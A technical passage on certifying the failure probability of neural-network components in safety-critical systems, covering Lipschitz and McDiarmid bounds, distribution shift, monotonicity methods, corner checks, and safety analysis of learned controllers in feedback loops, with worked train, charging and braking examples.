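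Developers can estimate the mean by running the network on noisy copies of the image, which need no new labels. The average of N outputs is a Lipschitz function of all the noise values, with a bound of L/√N. With 1,000 copies and the numbers above, the true mean is at most 0.012 below the average, at 99.9% confidence. If the average is 0.5, the analyst can use t = 0.488 and obtain a failure probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁶. Testing alone would need about a million failure-free copies to support the same claim with the same confidence. The developers must repeat the estimate for every scene in their sample.

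### When the noise is correlated or not Gaussian

Correlated noise has a larger effect than independent noise. For Gaussian inputs in general, *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) shows that the spread of the output scales with L times the square root of the covariance matrix's norm, so this square root replaces σ. For two inputs with σ = 0.05, a correlation of 0.9 raises the limit from 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.4 × 10⁻³. If a drift in brightness moves all n pixels together, σ√n replaces σ and the advantage over a certified ball disappears.

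Rare disturbances can matter more than the Gaussian part of the noise. If one image in 10,000 suffers a sensor dropout, the failure probability may be 10⁻⁴ higher, however small the Lipschitz constant L is. A sample of 10,000 images without a dropout shows only, at 95% confidence, that the dropout rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁴. A claim that the failure probability is near 10⁻⁶ therefore relies on knowledge of the sensor that such a sample cannot provide.

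For independent noise that is bounded but not Gaussian, Chen and Cai's corresponding theorem requires f to be convex. A ReLU network with only non-negative weights is convex, but the margin of an ordinary classifier generally is not.

Other methods replace the global Lipschitz bound with local information. *PROVEN* (2018) encloses the margin between two linear functions near an input and uses them to bound the probability that the margin stays positive. Couellan's *Probabilistic Robustness Estimates for Feed-forward Neural Networks* estimates the network's local variation at the training points, so it can miss steep slopes elsewhere. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) adds that Couellan's bounds do not directly certify a low probability of misclassification. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network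 models*, derive the output distribution of networks whose activation function keeps a small slope for negative values. They find that a linear approximation gives accurate statistics even for large perturbations, but it does not provide an upper bound.

### McDiarmid's inequality

McDiarmid's inequality needs neither Gaussian noise nor convexity. Suppose that K inputs are independent and that changing input k alone can change the output by at most Dₖ. Then, for any r > 0,

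P(f(X) ≤ E[f(X)] − r) ≤ exp(−2r²/(D₁² + … + D_K²)).

In *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification for Legacy Data Observations of Lipschitz Functions*, Sullivan, McKerns and colleagues (2012) obtain each Dₖ by multiplying the Lipschitz bound for input k by the width of that input's range.

Suppose that the train's speed sensor is accurate to within 0.5 m/s and its brake monitor to within 0.01 m/s². Given the network's bounds of 105 m per m/s and 5,200 m per m/s², the estimate can vary by at most 105 m across the speed sensor's error range and 104 m across the brake monitor's. If the estimate is on average 20 m too short at some speed and deceleration, it must fall another 180 m before the component fails. By McDiarmid's inequality, the probability of this is at most 5.1%.

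That is far too high for a safety claim, and the inequality is rarely useful with so few inputs. To support a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, r must be at least 2.4 times √(D₁² + … + D_K²). But the output cannot differ from its mean by more than D₁ + … + D_K, which is at most √K times that square root. With five inputs or fewer, any r large enough for the inequality to support 10⁻⁵ is therefore larger than the greatest possible difference, so failure is impossible. The analyst could have shown this by adding the ranges.

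With many inputs, McDiarmid's inequality can be much weaker than the theorem for convex functions. Chen and Cai compare the two for the length of a vector, √(x₁² + … + xₙ²). For 100 independent inputs between 0 and 1, the convex theorem limits the probability of a deviation of 5 in either direction to 7.5 × 10⁻⁶. McDiarmid's inequality gives a limit of 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

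The independence assumption also needs evidence. If the train derives both speed and deceleration from the same wheel sensor, one fault can shift both inputs in the dangerous direction, and the 5.1% figure no longer holds.

### The least upper bound that the evidence allows

McDiarmid's inequality can give a looser bound than its assumptions allow. In *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2010) consider every combination of a function and an input distribution that fits the available information. The highest failure probability among these combinations is the tightest upper bound the information supports. If it is below the acceptable limit, the system is safe. If the lowest failure probability exceeds the limit, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the information is insufficient to decide.

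For two independent inputs and a fall of r between |D₁ − D₂| and D₁ + D₂, the least upper bound on the probability of failure is (D₁ + D₂ − r)²/(4D₁D₂). This reduces the train's bound from 5.1% to 1.9%. Failure is impossible when r is at least D₁ + D₂, which is 209 m for the train. The formula in the paper's introduction reverses this condition and assigns a probability of zero when r is below D₁ + D₂, so an assessor should check it before copying it.

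Owhadi and colleagues apply the framework to a small steel ball that hits a steel plate at 2.1 to 2.8 km/s. Failure means the ball does not pierce the plate. The plate's thickness, the angle and the speed vary independently, and the mean area of the hole is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm².

| Information about the response | Method | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the effect of each input | McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
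| Range of the effect of each input | Least upper bound | 43.7% |
| Complete formula | Numerical search | 37.9% |

Owhadi and colleagues label the last figure a numerical result, not a theorem. A safety argument would instead need a bound that the solver has proven, as in a mixed-integer proof of monotonicity.

Sullivan and colleagues also use known outputs at particular inputs to bound the probability of failure. These inputs need not follow the operational profile. For example, suppose a function of one input between 0 and 1 has a Lipschitz bound of 1 and a mean of at least 0.5, and fails when its output is zero or less. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability of failure at 61%, and the least upper bound without data is 50%. If the output at 0.375 is known to be 0.125, the output cannot exceed 0.75 anywhere. At least two thirds of the inputs must then succeed to keep the mean at 0.5,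 so the bound falls to 33%.

A better test result can give a worse bound. If the output at the same input is 0.5, the bound is 43%, because higher outputs elsewhere can compensate for more failures. If the output is 0.7, failure is impossible. In the main physical example, only 2 of the 32 data points determine the bound.

These bounds remain high because a mean gives little information about rare failures. In the one-input case without data, the mean would have to reach 99.999% of the largest possible range before the bound fell to 10⁻⁵. The method is more useful for finding which further information would lower the bound. *A Learning-Based Optimal Uncertainty Quantification Method and Its Application to Ballistic Impact* (2022) covers the case of a known function with an unknown input distribution, which is also the situation of a developer who has the finished network but not the operational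 profile.

### A changed operational profile

Suppose the developers test a classifier on one profile, P, and the operator uses it on another, Q. The *Wasserstein distance* between P and Q is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn P into Q. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) explains that the mean of a function with Lipschitz bound L changes between P and Q by at most L times this distance.

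This rule does not apply to the pfd directly, because the pfd is the mean of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a failure. If every test input lies just on the safe side of a decision boundary, a tiny shift can raise the pfd from 0 to 1. The analyst can replace the jump with a slope by using the loss

min(1, max(0, 1 − m/γ)),

where m is the margin and γ > 0 is a chosen width. The loss is 1 whenever the classifier fails, so its mean is at least the pfd. If the margin has a Lipschitz bound L, the loss has a bound of L/γ, and therefore

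pfd under Q ≤ mean loss under P + (L/γ) · W(P, Q).

With L = 2, γ = 0.5 and a distance of 0.0005, a mean loss of 0.001 rises to at most 0.001 + 4 × 0.0005 = 0.003. A test of about 3,000 labelled inputs, all with a margin of at least 0.5, would support the mean loss of 0.001 at 95% confidence. As with the certified region, the developers must fix γ before seeing the test results.

*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) calculates the exact worst case over all profiles within a given distance. In the worst case, the inputs nearest to failure move just far enough to fail. In the example, an input with a margin of 0.5 must move at least 0.25 to fail, so an average movement of 0.0005 can make at most another 0.2% of inputs fail. With the 0.1% already counted, the total is again 0.3%. The result would be lower if the analyst knew that the true distances to failure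 were greater than m/L.

The margin also jumps where the correct label changes, even if the network's scores do not. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) addresses this by measuring the distance over inputs and labels together. In the example, counting any change of label as a movement of γ/L = 0.25 is enough, because the loss cannot change by more than 1. If the share of stop signs rises by one percentage point and the share of give-way signs falls by the same amount, this alone adds 0.0025 to the distance and 0.01 to the bound.

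### How the distance could be known

Estimating the distance from samples is impractical with more than a few inputs. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the distance between a sample of N points and the true profile shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the distance takes 1,024 times as many samples. Reaching 0.0005 would take about 10³³ samples if the constant of proportionality were 1. Estimation is faster if the analyst knows the profile belongs to a simple family, such as the Gaussian distributions, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

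Knowing what caused the shift is more useful. If the operator replaces a sensor and the new one changes each input by at most 0.0005, pairing every old reading with its new value proves that the distance between the old and new profiles is at most 0.0005. Data can refute such a claim. If the average of one scaled input moves from 0.50 to 0.52, the distance is at least 0.02, which adds at least 0.08 to the bound in the example.

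For a target of 10⁻⁵, the distance in the example would have to be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ even with a mean loss of zero. Limiting how far each input moves gives a much better result than limiting the average movement. If no input moves by more than 0.0005 and no correct label changes, no margin falls by more than 0.001. The pfd under Q is then at most the probability under P of a margin of 0.001 or less. About 300,000 independent tests, all with margins above 0.001, would support a claim of 10⁻⁵ for both profiles.

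### Methods that do not need a Lipschitz bound

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) avoids needing a global Lipschitz bound by randomly transforming the inputs while the network is in use. Its certificates cover all shifts within a given Wasserstein distance, including changes of colour that move an image very far in Euclidean distance. The certificates apply to the network together with the random transformations, so developers have to deploy both.

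*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two profiles assign to any set of inputs. Since the failing inputs form such a set, the pfd can rise by at most the total variation τ. This bound works well for rare new situations. If one demand in 1,000 comes from a kind of scene missing from the tests, at a distance of 1 from the tested scenes, total variation adds 0.001 to the bound and the Wasserstein method adds 0.004. If every reading has a small offset, total variation can be close to 1, and the Wasserstein method is better.

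In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) use total variation and related measures to account for the shift between a simulator and reality. They train a model to predict the path of a system tested in the simulator, then record the model's errors in further simulated runs. Without a shift, the error in the next run has at least a 99% probability of not exceeding the 99% quantile of the recorded errors, with a small correction for the sample size. If the total variation between simulator and reality may be as high as 0.004, keeping this guarantee with 1,000 recorded runs requires roughly the 99.5% quantile.

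The method cannot support a claim that the failure probability is τ or lower. Claiming 10⁻⁵ would therefore require evidence that the simulator and reality differ by less than 10⁻⁵ in total variation. Hashemi and colleagues leave the value of τ to the user.

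## From monotonicity to a failure probability

A Lipschitz bound extends the result of a passed test only to nearby inputs, within a distance that depends on the margin by which the component passed. Monotonicity can extend the same result across most of the operating domain, even if the component only just passed.

### How one test covers a whole box

Suppose a neural network sets the current for charging an electric car. Its inputs are the charge missing from the battery and the urgency the driver has selected, and a proof shows that the current never falls when either input rises. The network fails if the battery overheats. Battery engineers know that a higher current or a larger missing charge makes the battery hotter, so the margin (the temperature limit minus the peak temperature) never increases when either input rises. The book chapter *Monotony, Regularity and Robust Risk Measure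 Computation* justifies this step from the network to the battery by pointing out that a chain of monotonic models is itself monotonic.

One session without overheating then proves that all less severe sessions (those in which neither input is higher) are safe, and one with overheating proves that all more severe sessions fail. Model checking of learned controllers uses a similar assumption, called "monotonic safety".

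Suppose that in use the two inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with 1 the most severe. If a test at (0.8, 0.9) passes, the component is safe on a rectangle with an area of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the pfd is at most 0.28. If a test at (0.95, 0.95) fails, the component also fails on every input in a square with an area of 0.05² = 0.0025, so the pfd is at least 0.0025. A second pass at (0.9, 0.8) gives another rectangle with an area of 0.72, which overlaps the first by 0.64. The two rectangles together cover 0.80, so the upper bound falls to 0.20.

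These bounds have no confidence level because they do not depend on chance. The engineers can also choose the test points freely. If they had drawn two inputs at random and both had passed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability would be 78%.

Real inputs are rarely uniformly distributed. If they are independent, the analyst can replace each value with its percentile in the operational profile, which makes it uniform and preserves the order. For dependent inputs, it is simpler to keep the physical units and count how many recorded operating inputs lie outside the safe boxes, as with certified balls. The boxes do not depend on the profile, so if the profile changes, the analyst can repeat the count without running new tests.

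### Monotone reliability methods

Structural engineers developed this idea because a single simulation of a dam or a pressure vessel can take hours. De Rocquigny (2009), in *Structural reliability under monotony*, introduced a class of methods that bound a failure probability in this way, and Bousquet (2010), in *Accelerated Monte Carlo estimation of exceedance probabilities under monotonicity constraints*, worked out their theory. His version has four steps:

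1. Test points along the diagonal towards the most severe corner, halving the remaining distance each time, until a test fails.
2. Draw the next test at random from the undecided region, where the earlier results do not settle the outcome.
3. Add all less severe inputs to the safe region if the test passes, or all more severe ones to the failing region if it does not.
4. Recalculate both bounds and return to step 2.

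Both bounds converge to the true failure probability. A safety argument needs only the upper bound, but failing tests are still useful because they show where further tests would be wasted. In *Comparing conservative estimations of failure probabilities using sequential designs of experiments*, Moutoussamy, Rochet and colleagues replace the random draw with a search for the point expected to shrink the undecided region substantially whether the test passes or fails.

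Bousquet tested the method on a model of a river that floods when the water rises above a dike. With two uncertain inputs, the river's discharge and the friction of its bed, the flood probability was about 0.28%. After 1,000 runs, the gap between the upper and lower bounds averaged 5.6% of that value, so the average upper bound was at most 0.29%. About three of 1,000 ordinary random runs would end in a flood, which would give a looser upper bound of 0.8% at 95% confidence.

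The result reverses when two altitudes of the river bed are also uncertain. The flood probability is then about 1%, and after 1,000 runs the gap between the bounds averaged three times that probability, which puts the average upper bound between 3% and 4%. The same number of ordinary random runs would give about ten floods and a 95% upper bound of 1.7%. Bousquet also derives a best estimate that lies between the two bounds, but with four inputs and 100 runs it averaged 1.5%, about 50% above the true value. The estimate can also be too low, so it should not replace the upper bound in a safety argument.

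### The effect of the number of inputs

A safe point at 0.9 in every input covers 81% of the domain with two inputs but only 35% with ten. *Dynamic bounds coupled with Monte Carlo simulations* (2011) reports that a related method reduced the computation by a factor of 130 in an example with two inputs and by a factor of nine in one with four. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) lists typical upper bounds from such methods. For comparison, the last column below gives the 95% bound that the same number of random runs would support if none failed.

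| Inputs | Runs | True probability | Upper bound from monotonicity | 95% bound from failure-free random runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻² |
| 4 | 200 | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻² |
| 5 | 250 | 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻² |
| 6 | 300 | 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² |

Monotonicity improves the bound by a factor of 20 or more with up to five inputs but gives no improvement with six, although the true probability in that row is also ten times higher.

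Rare failures are harder to bound tightly. In another example from the 2024 review, with four inputs and 200 runs, the gap was 2.4 times the true probability when that was 5%, and 8.6 times when it was 0.05%. The review puts the upper bound at about five times the true value, but that is too low for the rarest case. None of its examples has a failure probability below 10⁻⁴, so there is little evidence on how the methods perform for a target of 10⁻⁵.

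Bousquet, Klein and Moutoussamy (*Approximation of limit state surfaces in monotonic Monte Carlo settings*, 2015) simulated an extreme case in which every point in the input domain has the same outcome. If that outcome is a pass, the undecided share of the domain is the upper bound on the pfd. After 100 tests drawn from the undecided region, this share averaged 0.004% with two input variables, 14% with four and 93.5% with ten. With ten variables, 100 failure-free random demands would have supported a bound of 3%. One test at the most severe corner would have reduced the bound to zero, so engineers should always test that corner first.

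The paper also bounds the distance between the proven region and the true boundary between safe and failing inputs. With n random tests and d inputs, this distance shrinks at least as fast as (log n/n)^(1/d), provided the boundary has no extremely sharp peaks. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes four times as many tests with two inputs and about 1,000 times as many with ten. Choosing the tests one after another shrinks the distance faster, and much faster with a single input, but in the simulation this advantage had almost vanished at ten inputs.

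Calculating the exact volume of many overlapping boxes becomes too slow beyond four or five inputs, according to Bousquet's 2010 paper. The analyst then has to estimate the volume from random points, so the upper bound holds only at some confidence level, not with certainty.

### A monotone network can have an error that is not monotone

In the charging example, failure means crossing a fixed temperature limit. An estimator, by contrast, fails when its output is too far from a reference function that also changes with the inputs, so proving that the estimator is monotone does not show that its error is monotone.

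Suppose a car brakes at 5 m/s², so its true braking distance from speed v is g(v) = v²/10. A network f estimates this distance as 98 m for every speed from 30 to 32 m/s and as 112 m at 33 m/s, and its estimate never falls as speed rises. The estimate is safe at 30 m/s, where the true distance is 90 m, and at 33 m/s, where it is 108.9 m. At 32 m/s the true distance is 102.4 m, so the estimate is 4.4 m too short. An analyst who took the safe estimate at 33 m/s as proof of safety at all lower speeds would miss this failure.

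### The corner check

If the reference function is monotone as well, the analyst can divide the domain into cells and compare the network at one corner of each cell with the reference function at the opposite corner. Let a be the corner of a cell where every input is lowest and b the corner where every input is highest. For any input x in the cell,

f(x) ≥ f(a) and g(b) ≥ g(x).

If f(a) ≥ g(b), it follows that f(x) ≥ g(x), so the network never underestimates anywhere in the cell.

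For the cell from 30 to 31 m/s, the true distance at the upper end is g(31) = 96.1 m. A network with f(30) = 98 m passes the check, so the whole cell is safe. With f(30) = 95 m the check fails, although the network may still be safe. Halving the cell can show that it is. Since g(30.5) = 93.0 m, the lower half passes, and the upper half passes too if f(30.5) is at least 96.1 m.

To pass the check, the network must overestimate the distance at the lower corner by at least as much as the true distance rises across the cell. This rise is 6.1 m for this cell but only 0.6 m for a cell from 30 to 30.1 m/s. Smaller cells therefore let a more accurate network pass, but they need more trusted values. By the same reasoning, the overestimate f(x) − g(x) is at most f(b) − g(a) anywhere in the cell.

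The train's on-board computer adds 200 m to every estimate, so the condition becomes f(a) + 200 m ≥ g(b), where b is the corner with the highest speed and the weakest brakes. With the 2,500 cells used earlier for the Lipschitz bound, the true distance rises by at most 156 m across a cell. In the steepest cell, the network can therefore underestimate the distance at corner a by up to 43 m and still meet the condition. The Lipschitz calculation allowed 36 m at the centre, so the two methods are about equally strict for that cell, but the corner check needs no slope bound for either function.

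It also permits much larger cells where the curve is flat. With the weakest brakes, the true stopping distance from 17.8 m/s is 198 m, which is less than the allowance. If the network's estimate at standstill with the strongest brakes is not negative, one cell covers every speed up to 17.8 m/s and every level of braking.

The cells that pass form a certified region, and the analyst can bound the pfd by counting the operating inputs outside it, as with certified balls. The developers must subtract the tolerance τ, the rounding allowance and any measurement error in g(b) from the margin at each corner. The remaining assumption is that the true quantity is monotone. No property of the network can support this assumption, and it would be false in the earlier example of brakes that grip poorly when cold.

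*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) uses the monotonicity of the reference function to train a network that never underestimates an aircraft's braking distance. It constructs "majoring points", which overstate the true distance enough to cover the inputs between them, and trains a monotone network on these points. The guarantee reduced accuracy. The root mean square error was 445.7, compared with 3.3 for a network trained on the true distances without a guarantee. Adding 300 to all training distances gave an error of 302.6, also without a guarantee.

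A network that is not monotone can pass a similar check if a verifier proves a lower bound on its output in each cell, which is then used in place of f(a). Ducoffe computes such bounds and splits cells where they are too loose, without needing more values of the reference function. She also describes statistical guarantees of overestimation that do not depend on monotonicity.

### When only some inputs are monotone

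Few components are monotone in every input. Bousquet noted in 2010 that the real applications until then had at most four inputs, and suspected that monotonicity mainly describes the most influential inputs. For the pixels of a camera image, there is generally no direction of change that always makes the situation more severe.

Suppose the charging component also receives the battery's initial temperature. A warm battery starts closer to the limit, while a cold one has a higher resistance and heats up more. The most dangerous temperature could lie anywhere in the range, so passing tests at both ends don't rule out a failure in between. The engineers can still set the missing charge and the urgency to their most severe values and draw only the temperature from the operational profile. If 3,000 such tests produce no failure, the pfd is at most 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. This bound holds for any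 distribution of the two fixed inputs, even if they depend on the temperature, because a session that fails at milder values would also fail at the most severe ones at the same temperature.

If the battery overheats at the most severe values, the engineers can instead fix each of the two inputs at its 99.9th percentile. One or both inputs exceed these values on at most 0.2% of demands, which adds 0.002 to the bound. The fixed values must together lie inside the domain of the proof and be physically possible. A train, for example, cannot have its highest speed and its lowest kinetic energy at the same time.

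An input can be fixed this way only if the margin is monotone in it. The train's speed therefore cannot be fixed, because the error in the distance estimate can rise and fall as the train goes faster.

| What holds for the input | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|
| The margin is monotone in it | Fix it at its most severe value or at a high percentile |
| The network and the reference function are both monotone in it, but the error is not | Divide its range into cells and use the corner check |
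| Only the reference function is monotone in it | Divide its range and prove a lower limit on the output in each cell |
| None of these | Draw it from the operational profile, or bound both functions over small ranges of it |

For the last kind of input, Lipschitz bounds can cover the values between tested temperatures, while monotonicity covers the other inputs. Another option, proposed in Bousquet's 2024 review, is to use a few tests to bound the failure probability separately for given values of the non-monotone inputs. The analyst could then average these upper bounds over a sample of such values and allow for sampling error.

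The same review suggests that the Lipschitz property may be easier to defend than monotonicity in applications. For physical quantities such as stopping distance, monotonicity seems at least as likely to be the easier one to defend. A brake engineer can usually say with confidence that a faster train needs more distance to stop, but would have to measure or calculate how much more.

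## Learned controllers in a feedback loop

A learned controller affects its own next input, so a safety argument cannot treat each demand separately, as it can for a classifier or an estimator. If the controller steers a car slightly wrong, the next camera image shows the road from a slightly wrong position. A certificate that limits the controller's error at one moment is therefore not enough to limit how far the car drifts over a minute. The analyst has to combine it with the dynamics of the *plant*, the physical system under control.

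### How errors grow from step to step

Suppose that a difference of 1 in the plant's present state changes its next state by at most A, and that a difference of 1 in the control changes it by at most B. If the controller has a Lipschitz bound L, two runs that differ by e now can differ by at most (A + B · L) · e one step later. Call this factor q. If disturbances such as gusts of wind add at most w per step, the difference after n steps is at most

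eₙ ≤ qⁿ · e₀ + w · (1 + q + … + qⁿ⁻¹).

With a factor of 1.1, the initial difference grows to about 117 times its size in 50 steps, and the disturbances can add up to 1,164 times w. With a factor of 0.9, the initial difference shrinks to 0.5% of its size in 50 steps, and the disturbances never add more than 10 times w, however long the system runs.

The formula is often too pessimistic because a Lipschitz bound limits how much the controller's output can change, but not in which direction. Let x be a car's offset from the centre of its lane, and let the controller set a sideways speed u ten times a second, so that the next offset is x + 0.1u. Then A is 1 and B is 0.1. The controller u = −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the formula gives q = 1.1, but the next offset is 0.9x. The formula's bound must also hold for u = +x, which has the same Lipschitz constant and steers the car out of its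 lane. For a plant with A = 1, the formula can never give a factor below 1.

A signed slope range solves the problem in this example. If the analyst proves that the controller's slope always lies between −1.5 and −1, the factor lies between 0.85 and 0.9. Monotonicity and a Lipschitz bound of 1 give a slope between −1 and 0, so the factor is at most 1. Errors then no longer grow exponentially, but disturbances can still increase them by w per step.

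The proof must also cover every state the loop can reach. Suppose the slope range holds within 1 m of the lane centre, the controller outputs zero at the centre, and a gust moves the car by at most 0.02 m per step. A car that starts within 0.2 m of the centre then stays within 0.2 m. If gusts could move the car by 0.12 m per step, the limit on its distance from the centre would be 1.2 m, so it could leave the region where the proof applies.

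### A tighter analysis of the whole loop

One signed slope is no longer enough when the system has several state variables. Wang and colleagues compare three stability tests for this case. The small-gain test describes the plant in detail but replaces the network with its Lipschitz bound, so it loses the direction of the feedback. The full test puts the plant and every layer of the network into one matrix inequality, which soon becomes too large to solve. Their method uses a fast Lipschitz algorithm for all layers except the last and adds a term that links changes in the network's input to changes in its output. This term preserves some information about direction, and setting it to zero gives the small-gain test.

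All three tests bound the *incremental gain*, which is the largest ratio of the difference in outputs to the difference in disturbances between any two runs that start in the same state. Each difference is measured as the square root of the sum of squares over all steps. In one example, a conventional controller with a correction from a network steers a 12 kg spacecraft towards another, and each thruster's force may be wrong by 5%. The full test bounds the gain by 1.15, the new method by 1.23 and the small-gain test by 1.79. For a simpler plant, the full test ran out of memory at 80 layers of 50 units, while the new method gave a bound at 5,000 layers.

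A safety limit usually applies to the largest error at any moment, and that error can grow with the length of the run even if the gain is small. If the disturbance is at most w in each of n steps, a gain of 1.23 allows an error of 1.23 · w · √n in one step. For a thrust disturbance of 0.01 N over an hour of one-second steps, this is 0.74 m. Wang and colleagues also prove that undisturbed runs approach each other, but they give a counterexample showing that the runs need not settle at any point. The analyst therefore has to show separately that at least one run ends in the right place.

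### From one step to a whole journey

If the analyst can bound only the probability of failure at each step, the *union bound* gives a bound for a longer period. The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the probabilities for all steps, even if the steps are not independent. At ten steps a second, an hour contains 36,000 steps, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per step gives a probability of at most 0.036 of any failure in an hour. Meeting a target of 10⁻⁵ an hour with this bound would require a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per step.

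The probability per step must apply to the states that this controller reaches, so the operational profile depends on the network. Recordings of a careful human driver contain few images from the edge of the lane, but a controller that drifts will encounter many. Retraining the controller can therefore change the profile even if the roads and the weather stay the same.

Correlated perception errors invalidate arguments that multiply probabilities as if the errors were independent, but the union bound still holds. Suppose a car hits an obstacle only if its camera misses the obstacle in ten consecutive frames, and the camera misses it in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 10⁻¹⁰. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%. A filter that requires two detections in three frames reduces a 10% miss rate to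 2.8% if the misses are independent, but the rate stays at 10% if the three frames always fail together.

*Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) includes such correlations in a model of emergency braking. The car's object detector is more likely to detect the obstacle at close range, and its consecutive results tend to agree because the weather and the car's position hardly change between frames. The probability of detection in the model therefore depends on the distance, in 10 m bins, and on the last three results. Cleaveland and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 180,500 images recorded in 500 simulated approaches.

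### Monotonic Safety

In the braking system, a filter requires two detections in three frames, and the controller then chooses no braking, light braking or full braking based on distance and speed. The car is safe if it always stays more than 5 m from the obstacle. A probabilistic model checker, a program that analyses all possible runs of a model, can calculate the probability that the car is safe if the model has finitely many states. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore divide distance and speed into small boxes.

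Different states in one box can lead to different next boxes, and the model assigns no probabilities to these *non-deterministic* transitions. The checker has to find the combination of transitions that makes the car least safe. The result is sound, but the search is slow because each additional box multiplies the number of combinations.

Monotonic Safety is an assumption that reduces the number of choices. It is a partial order on states in which s₁ ranks above s₂ only if the car is at least as likely to stay safe from s₁ as from s₂, for every worst-case combination of choices. Engineers supply the order from their knowledge of the system. For braking, they assume that a greater distance is safer at equal speed and that a lower speed is safer at equal distance. The order is partial because it does not rank a car that is further away and faster against one that is nearer and slower.

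The analyst then trims the model by deleting the transition to s₁ whenever a box can lead to both s₁ and s₂ and s₁ ranks above s₂. This is conservative. If a worst-case combination of choices uses the deleted transition from some state s, redirecting that transition to s₂ leaves the probability of reaching s unchanged, because no run visits s twice. It also cannot raise the probability of staying safe after s, because s₂ is no safer than s₁. The redirected combination is therefore also a worst case, and it exists in the trimmed model, so both models have the same lowest safety probability. Repeating this argument covers every deletion.

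Cleaveland and colleagues compared the results with 300 simulated approaches from 160 m at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 20 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 10% for the crash probability. The trimmed model predicted a higher crash probability than the simulations showed, and took about a tenth as long to analyze as the untrimmed model. In a second system, a controller fills several water tanks from one source, using learned estimates of their levels that are sometimes very wrong. The engineers assume that a level closer to the middle of a tank is safer. Trimming made the analysis up to 100 times faster and gave similar probabilities. Reversing the assumed order of safety in either system produced much higher safety probabilities, which supports the direction the engineers chose.

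A statistical method samples combinations of choices at random and reports the lowest safety probability it finds. It can miss the worst case, so its result tends to be too optimistic. In a test with a car at 160 m and 18 m/s, ten samples from the untrimmed model gave a safety probability of 96.6% in about ten minutes, while one sample from the trimmed model gave 84.6% in 12 seconds. The conservatism proof for this method needs the stronger assumption that the order holds for all combinations of choices.

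### Where the order fails

Being closer to an obstacle can be safer if it improves perception. In one counterexample, a car travels at 11 m/s, looks for the obstacle once a second and loses 10 m/s in each second of braking. Its probability of detection falls steadily from 100% at the obstacle to zero at 20 m. The car has a 31.5% probability of avoiding a crash if it starts 13 m away, but only 29.6% if it starts 14 m away. In both cases it must detect the obstacle at the first attempt, with a probability of 35% at 13 m and 30% at 14 m. Starting a metre further back gives the car another chance later, but this does not make up for the lower probability of detection at the first attempt.

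Driving faster can also be safer. Suppose the car detects the obstacle half of the time and brakes at 3 m/s² beyond 11 m and at 10 m/s² within 11 m. Starting from 20 m, it stays safe with probability 50% at 9 m/s but only 34% at 8 m/s. The faster car is at 11 m after one second and can brake fully, while the slower one is at 12 m and can brake only lightly. This controller is monotone, since it never brakes less when the obstacle is closer, so proving that a controller is monotone does not prove Monotonic Safety.

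To see how often the order fails, Cleaveland and colleagues built two models small enough to check every combination of choices.

| Small model | Combinations | Lowest safety probability, untrimmed | Same, trimmed | State pairs whose order always held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking from 9 m at 1.2 m/s | 11,664 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 15 of 17 |
| One water tank | 1,024 | 26.1% | 30.3% | 2 of 5 |

In both cases, the system looked safer in the trimmed model than in the untrimmed one. Trimming lowered the car's computed failure probability from 1.4% to 1.0%. Cleaveland and colleagues nevertheless describe trimmed models as conservative in practice, because the large braking model still predicted more crashes than occurred in simulation. That margin came from other pessimistic simplifications, such as the boxes, and nobody has shown that it always exceeds the error from trimming. Engineers should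 treat the trimmed result in a safety case as an estimate unless they can prove the order, especially near the distances and speeds where the controller changes its braking.

### Monotone barrier functions

A *barrier function* can prove that a system never enters an unsafe state, so the safety argument doesn't have to add up a probability of failure for each step. The function assigns a number B(x) to every state x, which is at most γ in every starting state and at least η in every unsafe state. There must also be a limit δ, with γ ≤ δ < η, such that if B is at most δ now, it is also at most δ after the next step. B therefore starts at or below δ and stays there, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

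The last condition is hard to prove for all states. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) simplify it for monotone systems, in which raising any part of the state or the disturbance never lowers any part of the next state. They also require that raising any part of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. They prove that, under these conditions, a system is safe if and only if it has a monotone barrier function. They can therefore use a monotone network for B and train it until it passes a finite list of checks.

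Each check covers a whole box of states. In a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, B is at least B(a) everywhere, and its value after the next step is highest if the system starts at b with the largest disturbance. The analyst can skip the box if B(a) exceeds δ, and otherwise only has to check that the highest next-step value is at most δ.

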